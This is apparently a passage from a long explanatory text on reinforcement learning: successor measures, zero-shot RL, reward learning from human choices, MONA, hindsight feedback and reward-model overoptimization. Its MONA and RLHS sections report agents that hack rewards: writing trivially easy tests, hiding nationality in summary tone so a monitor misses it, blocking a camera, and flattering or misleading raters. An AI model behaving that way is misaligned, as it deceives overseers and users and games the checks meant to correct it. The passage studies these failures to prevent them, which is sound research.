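### An experiment on human choices

These differences let researchers test whether people store predicted visits. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, had 58 people play twenty short games. In each game, participants first watched sequences of three images that ended in rewards. For example, image 1 might lead to 3 and then to 5, which gives a large reward, while 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which gives a small one. Participants then rated which starting image they preferred.

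In the next phase, the sequences began at the middle images, and one of two things changed. In *reward revaluation*, the two final images swapped rewards. In *transition revaluation*, the middle images swapped successors, so that 3 now led to 6 and 4 to 5. Either change made image 2 the better start. Participants never saw the starting images during this phase, so when they rated them again, they had to work out how the change affected them.

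| What the person stores | After a reward change | After a transition change |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Preference stays the same | Preference stays the same |
| Predicted visits | Preference reverses | Preference stays the same |
| A one-step model, used to plan | Preference reverses | Preference reverses |

Participants changed their preferences more after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Neither stored values, a full model, nor any fixed mixture of the two predicts this gap. But the t statistics imply that the gap was small, about 0.4 standard deviations. Compared with control games in which nothing changed, preferences shifted by about 1.3 standard deviations after a reward change and 1.2 after a transition change. Someone who relied only on predicted visits would not have shifted at all after a transition change.

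Momennejad and colleagues therefore conclude that people combine predicted visits with planning from a model. Participants also answered more slowly after transition changes, when they would have needed to plan, which fits this account. In a second experiment, participants chose their own way through a three-stage decision tree, and they again adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions.

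Another possible explanation is that people plan from a model but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. But participants in the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues learned both kinds of change equally quickly, which counts against this explanation.

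### What visit counts leave out

The successor measure also loses information, because each entry adds up visits over time and averages over chance. With γ = 0.5, a certain visit at step 2 counts as 0.5² = 0.25, and so does a 50 per cent chance of a visit at step 1. An agent that has stored only 0.25 cannot tell the two apart. It also cannot adjust the entry to a new discount factor, whereas an agent with a reward timeline could adjust to one.

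Visit counts also leave out which visits happen in the same future. For example, a hospital robot might choose between two plans that each depend on a coin toss. Under plan A, it either cleans the sickroom at step 1 and the kitchen at step 2, or cleans neither. Under plan B, it cleans either the sickroom at step 1 or the kitchen at step 2. If visits and rewards are discounted by half at each step, both plans give 0.25 visits to the sickroom and 0.125 to the kitchen. With a reward of 10 for cleaning the sickroom and 20 for the kitchen, both plans have a value of 5, but plan A returns either 10 or 0, while plan B always returns 5. If the hospital forbids going from the sickroom to the kitchen, only plan A breaks the rule, and it does so half the time.

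An inexpensive partial remedy is to store how the counts vary together. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, do this for *successor features*, which are expected totals of chosen features, such as time spent in each room, instead of visits to every state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the agent can score an action under any new weights by

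mean + (λ/2) × variance, where variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(i, j)

Here Cov(i, j) is the covariance of the totals for features i and j. The score approximates the exponential utility with the same λ. In the hospital, the covariance of the two room counts is positive under plan A and negative under plan B, so the variance is 25 for A and 0 for B. With λ = −0.1, plan A scores 3.75, close to its exact exponential utility of 3.80, and plan B scores 5.

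Gimelfarb and colleagues show why this matters when an agent reuses old policies. They trained one policy in a grid where two kinds of trap each carried a penalty of 20, and another where neither carried a penalty. The first policy took a safe route and the second a hazardous one. In the new task, only the first kind of trap carried a penalty. At each step the agent scored every action under both old policies and took the action with the highest score, a method called *generalized policy improvement*. The agent combined parts of the two routes into the best cautious route when the scores accounted for risk, but not when they were plain averages, even though both old policies were optimal for their own tasks.

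### A distribution over visit distributions

Covariances let the agent calculate the variance of the return, but not how bad the worst outcomes are. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) defines the *distributional successor measure*, which keeps more information. Each possible trajectory gives a record of the discounted visits to every state, and the measure is the probability distribution over these records.

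One of their illustrations is a T-shaped maze. The policy walks to the fork and then turns back with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/3. Each of the three futures has its own set of discounted visits, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The ordinary successor measure mixes them into a single set:

θ₁/6 + θ₂/2 + θ₃/3

The distributional version keeps all three sets with their probabilities. When a new reward arrives, the agent multiplies it by the visits in each set to get one return per future. Suppose the returns are 0 for turning back, 12 for the right arm and −6 for the left. The ordinary measure gives only their probability-weighted average, 4. The distributional measure also gives the one-in-three chance of a return of −6 and the mean of −5 over the worst 40 per cent of outcomes.

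This works only if each state has a fixed reward. If a visit to x gives a reward of 0 or 20 at random, the record shows the visit but not the reward. A designer would have to include the random outcome in the state.

Wiltzer and colleagues learn an approximation that they call a δ-model. It consists of several neural networks, each of which generates sample states from one kind of future. After the agent moves from state s to state s′, each network's training target is s itself with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state sampled from one of the networks' predictions at s′.

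A measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* then compares samples at two levels. The first measures how much the states from any two networks differ, and the second uses those differences to measure how far the collection of networks is from the collection of targets. Without the second comparison, the networks tend to learn the same average. Wiltzer and colleagues saw this in a grid where wind pushes the agent towards the corners. The networks they trained independently all predicted similar visits, whereas the networks in the δ-model separated the corners.

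They also tested predictions for rewards not used in training. The δ-model estimated return distributions much more accurately than simulations from a learned one-step model, whose errors accumulated over long trajectories. In the windy grid, it correctly ranked two policies under two new rewards, both by mean return and by the mean of the worst 40 per cent of returns. Under one of these rewards, the first policy had the higher mean but the second did better in the worst cases, so an ordinary successor measure, which gives only means, would have ranked them wrongly for a cautious user.

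These tests used existing policies in two small simulated worlds, the windy grid and a pendulum. Finding the best cautious policy for a new reward is harder, because the agent needs predictions for policies it has not yet followed. The records also preserve the order of events poorly. With γ = 0.99, swapping the visits at steps 1 and 2 changes each state's count by less than 0.01, and the error in a learned approximation could easily hide that change.

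### Preparing for rewards that nobody has specified

Since 2021 researchers have tried to scale this up into *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. The agent first learns about its world without knowing its task. When someone then supplies a reward, it must act well without further training or explicit planning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a system a "behavior foundation model". *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to agents with several objectives.

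Predicted visits for a single policy are not enough, as the parcel in the shed showed. An agent needs predictions for many policies and a quick way to find the right one. The best-known method, the *forward-backward representation*, compresses both into short vectors. Each state x has a vector B(x), and each action in each state has a vector F(s, a, z), where z is a code for a policy. The product of the two vectors approximates how often the agent will visit x after the action if it follows policy z, relative to how common x is in the training data. To handle a new reward, the agent takes three steps:

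1. It averages B(x) r(x) over the states in its data, and the result is the code z.
2. It multiplies F(s, a, z) by z to get a value for each action.
3. It takes the action with the highest value.

If the vectors represented the visits exactly, this would give the best policy for any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in a finite world, exact representation requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 104 squares with four possible moves would need at least 416 entries. With shorter vectors, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values.

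Compression can therefore bring back the original problem. Suppose the delivery robot's vectors are too short to distinguish the lawn from the car park, and the two are equally common in its data. The robot predicts 0.25 visits to each on either route. When the customer makes the lawn worth −4, the value of both routes falls from 10 to 9, so they remain tied. The robot has recorded the correction but cannot apply it to the right route. This is also an early collapse, because the vectors merged two states before anyone had decided whether their difference mattered.

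*TD-JEPA* (2025) proves, under simplifying conditions, that for any reward of limited size, the squared error in a policy's values is at most twice the training loss on the successor measure. This is consistent with the result of Zheng and colleagues, because the loss is not guaranteed to be small and their result does not limit the size of the reward.

Training can also fail because the policies depend on F, and the correct F depends on the policies. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by learning to predict state visits only for the policy that produced the data, then improving on that policy by one step when given a reward. In small test problems, this converged with errors 100,000 times smaller. Across ten simulated control domains, it performed 24 per cent better on new tasks on average. But Di Ventura and colleagues point out that such a method cannot guarantee the best policy,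 because its predictions still assume the old behaviour after the first step. A robot using it would still miss the parcel in the shed.

Di Ventura and colleagues trace the errors of zero-shot methods to three sources. An agent may fail to find the best of its policies, it may describe the new reward imperfectly, or its stored predictions may be inaccurate. In a small four-room grid, the methods they compared had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the first source by adding a search over the learned policies once the reward is known. Di Ventura and colleagues regard such searches as a borderline case of zero-shot learning, because they require more computation as the number of policies grows.

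*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the approach to goals that are not sums of rewards. A *general utility* here is a function of the whole set of expected visits, such as how evenly the agent covers an area. An agent that stored only the value for one reward could not evaluate such a goal.

### What each representation keeps

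What to store depends on which changes an agent's owner expects. The first five rows of this table assume that the agent's later policy and the workings of the world stay the same.

| Stored for each action | What it keeps | What can change without new learning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The average return | The scale of the rewards | One number |
| Reward timeline | The average reward at each step | The discount factor or a deadline | One number per step |
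| Return distribution | Possible returns and their probabilities | The attitude to risk | Many representative returns |
| Successor measure | Expected discounted visits to each state | The rewards of states | One number per state, or a compressed version that may merge states |
| Distributional successor measure | Possible sets of discounted visits and their probabilities | The rewards of states and the attitude to risk | Several models of future states, which are difficult to train |
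| Full trajectory model | States, their order, their timing and their probabilities | All of the above, as well as transitions and the later policy | Long simulations before a choice, in which errors accumulate |

The list is not a simple ranking, because a successor measure still works when any state's reward changes but not when the discount factor does, and the reverse is true of a reward timeline. The full model covers every case in principle, but its advantage depends on how accurate it remains over long simulations. In Wiltzer and colleagues' experiments, the errors of the learned one-step model outweighed that advantage.

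### Whether future agents will be steered by a single number

AI researchers disagree about whether designers should build representations like these. Some doubt that scalar rewards or utilities will control future agents, because a reward carries little information about what an agent could achieve from its current state. They would have the agent learn a richer description of its opportunities, such as the states it can expect to reach, weighted by their rewards. The weighting is meant to emphasize states worth achieving over states that merely occur.

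Others answer that designers should not engineer such a quantity by hand. An agent with a good model of its world can account for a new shortcut or reward in its plans immediately, without waiting for stored predictions to update. A large network trained on many tasks, each described in a prompt, may also learn whatever is useful about predicted visits by itself. They too doubt that one fixed reward function will control future agents, but they expect learning to supply the alternative.

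The first side replies that planning does not remove the single number. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, predicts only 16 steps ahead and uses a learned value for everything after that. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the sixteenth step have 85 per cent of the total weight, so most of the long-run prediction may still be a scalar. A prompt doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to decide what feedback the network learns from. Reward may be too crude a form of feedback, and a system trained to imitate human judgements would copy their flaws.

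The reply about planning seems right for systems of that kind, but weighting visits by reward would have prevented the robot from applying the customer's correction. Before the correction, the lawn had a reward of 0, so its weighted entry was 0.5 × 0 = 0, the same as for a place the robot never visits. The robot needed the unweighted count of 0.5 to apply the correction. If everything is left to a large network, then even if it learns to predict which states it will reach, the customer may have no way to find that prediction inside it or to change the reward attached to one state.

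## When human forecasts are learned as rewards

The delivery robot could apply its customer's correction because she told it exactly how much worse each crossing of the lawn had become. People seldom state rewards so directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is often used to train AI assistants, infers them instead. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns to maximize that function. But their choices also depend on what they expect to happen after the behaviour they see. If the program doesn't account for this, it records their forecasts as rewards, and an agent that adds up those rewards may do very badly by those people's own standards.

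### Means and ends in one number

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health. In the second case, health is a *terminal goal*, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants for what it leads to. A score of 1 for vegetables and 0 for ice cream fits both explanations of her choice.

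Their model of human choice comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. A person sees two partial trajectories, which are short stretches of behaviour, and scores each by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = (sum of the rewards of all states before the last) + V(last state)

Here V is the value she expects from the last state onwards. Someone judging a few moves of an unfinished chess game likewise considers how the game will probably continue from the final position. She usually picks the trajectory with the higher score. The probability that she picks the first is σ(first score − second score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 5 gives 99 per cent.

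The standard method of reward learning uses the same formula with V removed. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularized the method in 2017, already noticed that the rewards it learned anticipated later rewards.

### How value takes the place of reward

Marklund and colleagues prove that in one setting the standard method learns value and nothing else. Suppose each question compares two single steps from the same state s₀, one to state x and the other to state y. The person's scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). The reward r(s₀) cancels, so she picks x with probability σ(V(x) − V(y)). The program, which knows nothing of V, explains her choices by learned rewards r̂ and predicts σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)). With enough answers the two probabilities match, and therefore

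r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If the questions link all the states in a chain, this holds for every pair of states, and r̂ equals V plus a constant.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a person whose answers follow the model, and questions that compare only single steps. With longer trajectories, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. The proof also includes the last state's reward in the program's sum, although the paper's formula for the standard method leaves it out.

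### Staying in the queue

Marklund and colleagues show with a world of three states that such a mistake can produce the worst possible behaviour, though one might expect credit for useful intermediate steps to help an agent reach the goal faster. They call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and home, a queue and a concert have the same structure. A step at home has a reward of 0, a step in the queue −1, and the concert M. At each step at home, an agent that tries to leave reaches the queue with a small probability ε. From the queue it can go straight to the concert or stay. After the concert it returns home.

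If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves on spends on average 100 steps at home, one in the queue and one at the concert. Over these 102 steps it earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best average any policy can achieve. An agent that stays in the queue earns the worst, −1 a step.

These averages cover an unlimited future without discounting, so the value of a state is relative. It measures how much more an agent that always moves on will earn in total by starting there than by starting elsewhere. The concert is worth 19.81 more than home, which is its reward of 20 minus the average reward of 0.19 per step. The queue is worth 1.19 less than the concert, or 18.63 more than home. Its value is high because an agent already in the queue doesn't have a long wait before the next concert.

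| Policy | True average per step | Average if the queue's reward is 1 | Average if each state's reward is its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Stay in the queue | −1 | 1 | 18.63 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the learned rewards are correct for home and the concert, but the queue gets 1 instead of −1. This error is small compared with the concert's reward of 20, but it makes staying in the queue look almost five times as good as going to concerts. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the queue makes staying there look better than going to concerts.

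The agent goes wrong by adding up forecasts. The number 18.63 is correct as the value of being in the queue, because someone there can expect a concert. But when the agent treats 18.63 as a reward, it collects that amount again at every step, even if the concert never takes place. This is an early collapse, because the person reduced her forecast to a number before the agent did its own sum over time.

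A small share of value in the reward is enough. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V

for some β above 0 and up to 1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent stays in the queue once β exceeds about 6 per cent. If M is much larger, 1 per cent is nearly enough. Their Theorem 1 states the general result for this world. However small the minimum share of value, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the learned reward earns −1 a step. When the reward consists entirely of value, as in the case of single-step questions, M only has to exceed 1.01 at this ε.

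This can happen because the agent cannot often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit some state that has a high value and a reward well below average. If the agent could often visit the high-reward states, the same error would do no harm. For example, if ε were 1, a full round would take three steps and average (0 + 1 + 20)/3 = 7 under the learned reward, so the agent would go to concerts.

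### How far the example carries over

In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent could reach the top rung repeatedly but complete the level only once, and it stayed at the top of the ladder. Designers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles.

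Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until they can do without it. An AI that learns its rewards from therapists' transcripts may be rewarded for every minute of resistance. Those rewards would end once the patient was cured, so the AI could keep asking for one minute at a time. A provider who noticed this would correct it, but the AI might then exploit some other intermediate step.

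Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for practice, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they still expect forecasts to influence learned rewards heavily. The game shows the failure can occur in a trained system, but neither the game nor the theorem indicates how often it occurs in assistants that people use.

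### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to people's choices, one for reward and one for value. The agent then maximizes the reward and ignores the learned value. For this to work, the program needs questions in which rewards make a difference. Suppose a person compares two ways to spend three steps from the queue:

wait first: queue, queue, concert, home = −1 − 1 + 20 + V(home)
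go at once: queue, concert, home, home = −1 + 20 + 0 + V(home)

Both trajectories end at home, so V cancels and going at once scores 1 higher. She picks it 73 per cent of the time, and the program learns that a step in the queue is worse than a step at home. Asking her to compare single steps would have suggested the opposite, because she almost always prefers reaching the queue to staying at home.

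Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method can work under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that she ranks partial trajectories by the complete futures she imagines will follow, in a world where the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on the starting point. Under these axioms, any pair of reward and value functions that reproduces all her rankings contains a correct reward function. This holds even if she is quite wrong about how the world works, because her errors end up in the value function.

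They tested this on a grid of 25 squares with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach that corner, but one of them wrongly believed it could leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. That person therefore gave all the corners a high value. The method recovered the same reward from both people's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1. Guessing 0 for every square would give an error of 0.2. Learning was faster when both trajectories in a question ended in the same square, especially when values were large compared with rewards.

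Real people may not follow the bootstrapped model either. If they choose by rewards alone, the method still works, with a V of zero everywhere. The method can fail if they judge each action by its *advantage*, which is the action's Q-value minus that of the best action available. Going to the concert has an advantage of 0, and staying in the queue has an advantage of −1.19. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards behaves well, because staying in the queue now earns a negative reward at every step. Bradley Knox and colleagues pointed this out in 2024, but also found that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in a set of test tasks. Advantages also depend on beliefs about the world. If someone wrongly thinks that a robot can reach a treasure on the right by leaving the grid on the left, her choices imply that walking into the left wall has a high advantage. None of the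 three ways of reading her choices (rewards alone, advantages or bootstrapped returns) then recovers what she wants.

### Using a forecast for one step only

Another remedy is to keep the human forecast and stop the agent from adding it up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this approach myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer looks at each action and forecasts how much it will help later. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

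immediate reward + approval

and ignores the rewards and approvals of all later steps. In the queue, an overseer who knows the values gives an approval of 19.81 for going to the concert and 18.63 for staying. The agent compares the two and goes. An agent that added up the same approvals over time would stay.

The overseer still reduces her whole forecast for each action to one number, but the agent uses that number only to make its immediate choice, so the reduction is the last step before that choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward expected under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent's policy is also optimal if the expert's is.

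They designed the method to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan of several steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. With ordinary training it learned to write very easy tests and programs that failed on independent ones. The MONA model had lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.
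- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries and exceeded the best score possible without it. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. The MONA model did not use nationality.
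- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Planning over many steps, it blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

The evidence is clear but narrow. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings to encourage such hacking.

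The method does not correct the overseer's errors. If she approves of flattery, the agent learns to flatter, because flattery takes only one step. The agent also has an incentive to make an action look more useful to her than it is. It will not learn a good plan whose merit she cannot foresee. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo played a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would have given that move little approval. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer check.

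### Forecasting the rest of a conversation

Forecasting the effects of every reply a chat assistant gives would take an overseer a lot of work, so developers may simulate the future instead. *CollabLLM* (2025) trains assistants to account for how a reply affects the rest of a conversation. A simulation continues the conversation after each candidate reply, and a scoring function rates the whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal. A reply's *multiturn-aware reward* is based on these scores, so training favours replies that lead to conversations with higher scores.

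Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech. If the assistant writes one immediately, three in ten simulated conversations go smoothly and score 10, while the rest need many corrections and score 4, for an average of 5.8. If it first asks about the couple, every conversation scores 8. Someone who saw only the first reply might well prefer the immediate speech, but asking first has the higher forecast score.

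The scoring function first reduces each simulated conversation to a number, and the reward then combines the numbers from different conversations. The result is a value in the sense of the queue example, because it already includes the later turns. It is used correctly when training compares alternative replies at the same point, but adding it up over all the turns would count the same later turns many times.

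Errors in the simulation carry over into the reward. If the simulated user is more patient than real people, the assistant will ask too many questions. A conversation-level score also leaves out what happens after the conversation ends, unless the scoring function predicts it.

### Feedback after the consequences

The consequences of advice usually come after the conversation ends. Someone who asks a shopping assistant about televisions may leave satisfied and discover a week later that her new set lacks the feature she wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary feedback rewards an assistant for creating false hopes, because the person rating it has to forecast how useful the advice will be, and the assistant's words shape that forecast. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after the user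 acts on the advice, and only then asks for feedback.

The forecast now comes from the world model, which runs the simulation. It may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the assistant said, as long as nobody includes the conversation in the world model's prompt. The assistant therefore gains nothing by distorting the forecast. The predicted effects are also reduced to a single number later, because the evaluator rates a particular outcome and doesn't have to compress all her expectations into one rating.

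Liang and colleagues trained assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, using a larger language model as both evaluator and world model. They defined true utility as −1 if the user bought something that lacked a required feature, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one shopping test, an assistant trained on immediate feedback received a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. With the assistant's own, weaker world model, true utility was still 0.12.

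They then had 200 people use shopping assistants trained in the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given right after the conversation are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have missed the difference. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead training, although the participants were shopping to meet assigned requirements rather than their own needs.

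Simulated outcomes also have to reach far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps leaves out at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible return. With N = 20, this bound is 11 per cent at γ = 0.9 but 81 per cent at γ = 0.99. Twenty steps may therefore be enough to evaluate a television but far too few to evaluate a pension.

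### Whether feedback should depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because an agent can learn to exploit whatever determines the outcome. In a variant of the loan task, they had a second, fixed model read the agent's summary and make the loan decision, then based approval on the result. The agent still optimized only one step, but it learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and the second model responded to that signal. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to reward what looks good to an overseer in advance, and to address flattery and other single-step deception in other ways.

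The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways to influence the feedback. The shopping experiments show that an assistant can mislead a person who has to forecast, but an agent can also manipulate a simulated outcome if the simulation responds to its output. The simulated customer in those experiments did respond to the assistant's words when she decided what to buy. But those words could not change whether a television had the required resolution, so there was little to exploit. Hindsight feedback is therefore most convincing where someone can check the outcome independently of the agent. If an assistant recommends a business plan and another language model has to predict how it turns out, a plan that merely sounds successful may get a good simulated outcome, and the evaluator will still be rating a forecast.

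## Uncertainty about the value itself

An agent can predict exactly what an action will lead to and still not know the value of that result. A reward function learned from people's choices and a language model's rating of a simulated outcome are both estimates of that value. An agent that stores only its best guess for each action has no record of how far off the guess may be. It needs that record to compare guesses that differ in reliability and to decide whether to let a better-informed person overrule it.

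### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because picking the highest favours actions whose value was overestimated. The highest of a hundred averages 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value. In its simplest case, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are worth 0 and the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average overestimate of the chosen option is smaller when the true values lie further apart, which still holds after the paper's *Correction* (2007) to its simulation figures.

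The curse can also make the agent choose the wrong action. If an eleventh action is certain to be worth 1, the agent should take it, but at least one of the ten worthless actions will look better 82 per cent of the time. Q-learning has the same problem, because the Bellman optimality equation takes the highest estimate in every state and passes any overestimate back to the states before it.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards the typical value for actions of its kind and pulls hardest on the least reliable estimates. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

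m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (x − m)

For example, with m = 0 and τ = 1, shrinkage reverses the order of these two actions:

| Action | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Fraction kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

An agent that kept only the scores 3 and 2 would choose A and could not find its mistake. If all the errors had the same spread, shrinkage would correct the forecasts without changing their order.

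The agent also has to know how much the true values vary, which it can estimate from the whole group of scores. If ten estimates vary no more than their errors alone would make them, the true values probably hardly differ, and the agent should move all ten estimates almost to their mean. This is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later used this method.

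### Errors with heavy tails

Shrinking by a fixed fraction is correct only if errors are normal. Suppose an answer is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0) with equal probability, and its score is its worth plus an independent error. The chance that the answer is good depends on both the score and the distribution of the error. The table assumes errors with a scale of 1.

| Kind of error | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
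|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy | 71% | 55% | 50.5% |

If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that a huge score is strong evidence of a good answer. Laplace errors become rarer at a steady exponential rate, so beyond a certain point a higher score is no further evidence that the answer is good. Cauchy errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. With Cauchy errors, a score of 100 almost certainly results from an extreme error and is nearly as likely to belong to a bad answer as to a good one.

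In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the usual safeguard in training language models protects against such errors. Developers penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence.

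For instance, suppose the chance that an answer from the original model scores above t is 1/t². A model that gives an answer scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers raises its average score by about 20, while its divergence from the original is only about 0.00015. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 200. If errors produced the high scores, those answers may be worth no more than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes the model's true worth grow without limit.

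They also measured the scores of two reward models, including Starling 7B, and found them broadly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They warned that real errors are probably not independent of true worth. Research from 2026 suggests that this dependence matters more than the shape of the score distribution.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If Q(u) is the average true worth of answers that outscore a fraction u of all answers, the average worth of the chosen answer is

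V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

With N = 64, about half the chosen answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores, so a fault confined to that 1 per cent can ruin the result without noticeably changing the scorer's average accuracy. Gui and colleagues prove the pattern in the table above, assuming that true worth is bounded and errors are independent. As N grows, the chosen answer's worth approaches the best possible if the errors are normal, reaches a plateau if they are Laplace, and returns to that of a random answer if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normal.

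*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when extra answers start to hurt. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, while those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w and a larger spread σ_w. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

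N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

With spreads of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 answers if the means are 1 apart and at about 3,000 if they are 2 apart.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. When one model chose between two answers, correctness improved, but it then fell by 5.9 percentage points as the number of answers rose to 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start, and a Starling model with 7 billion parameters lost 16.5 points. Kwa and colleagues had found the scores of a Starling model of that size consistent with light tails, so light-tailed scores offer little reassurance. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the spread of the top scores did not predict where limiting the number of answers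 would help, while the correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well. But measuring that correctness requires checking answers, and a test with 32 answers per question cannot rule out a failure at 1,000.

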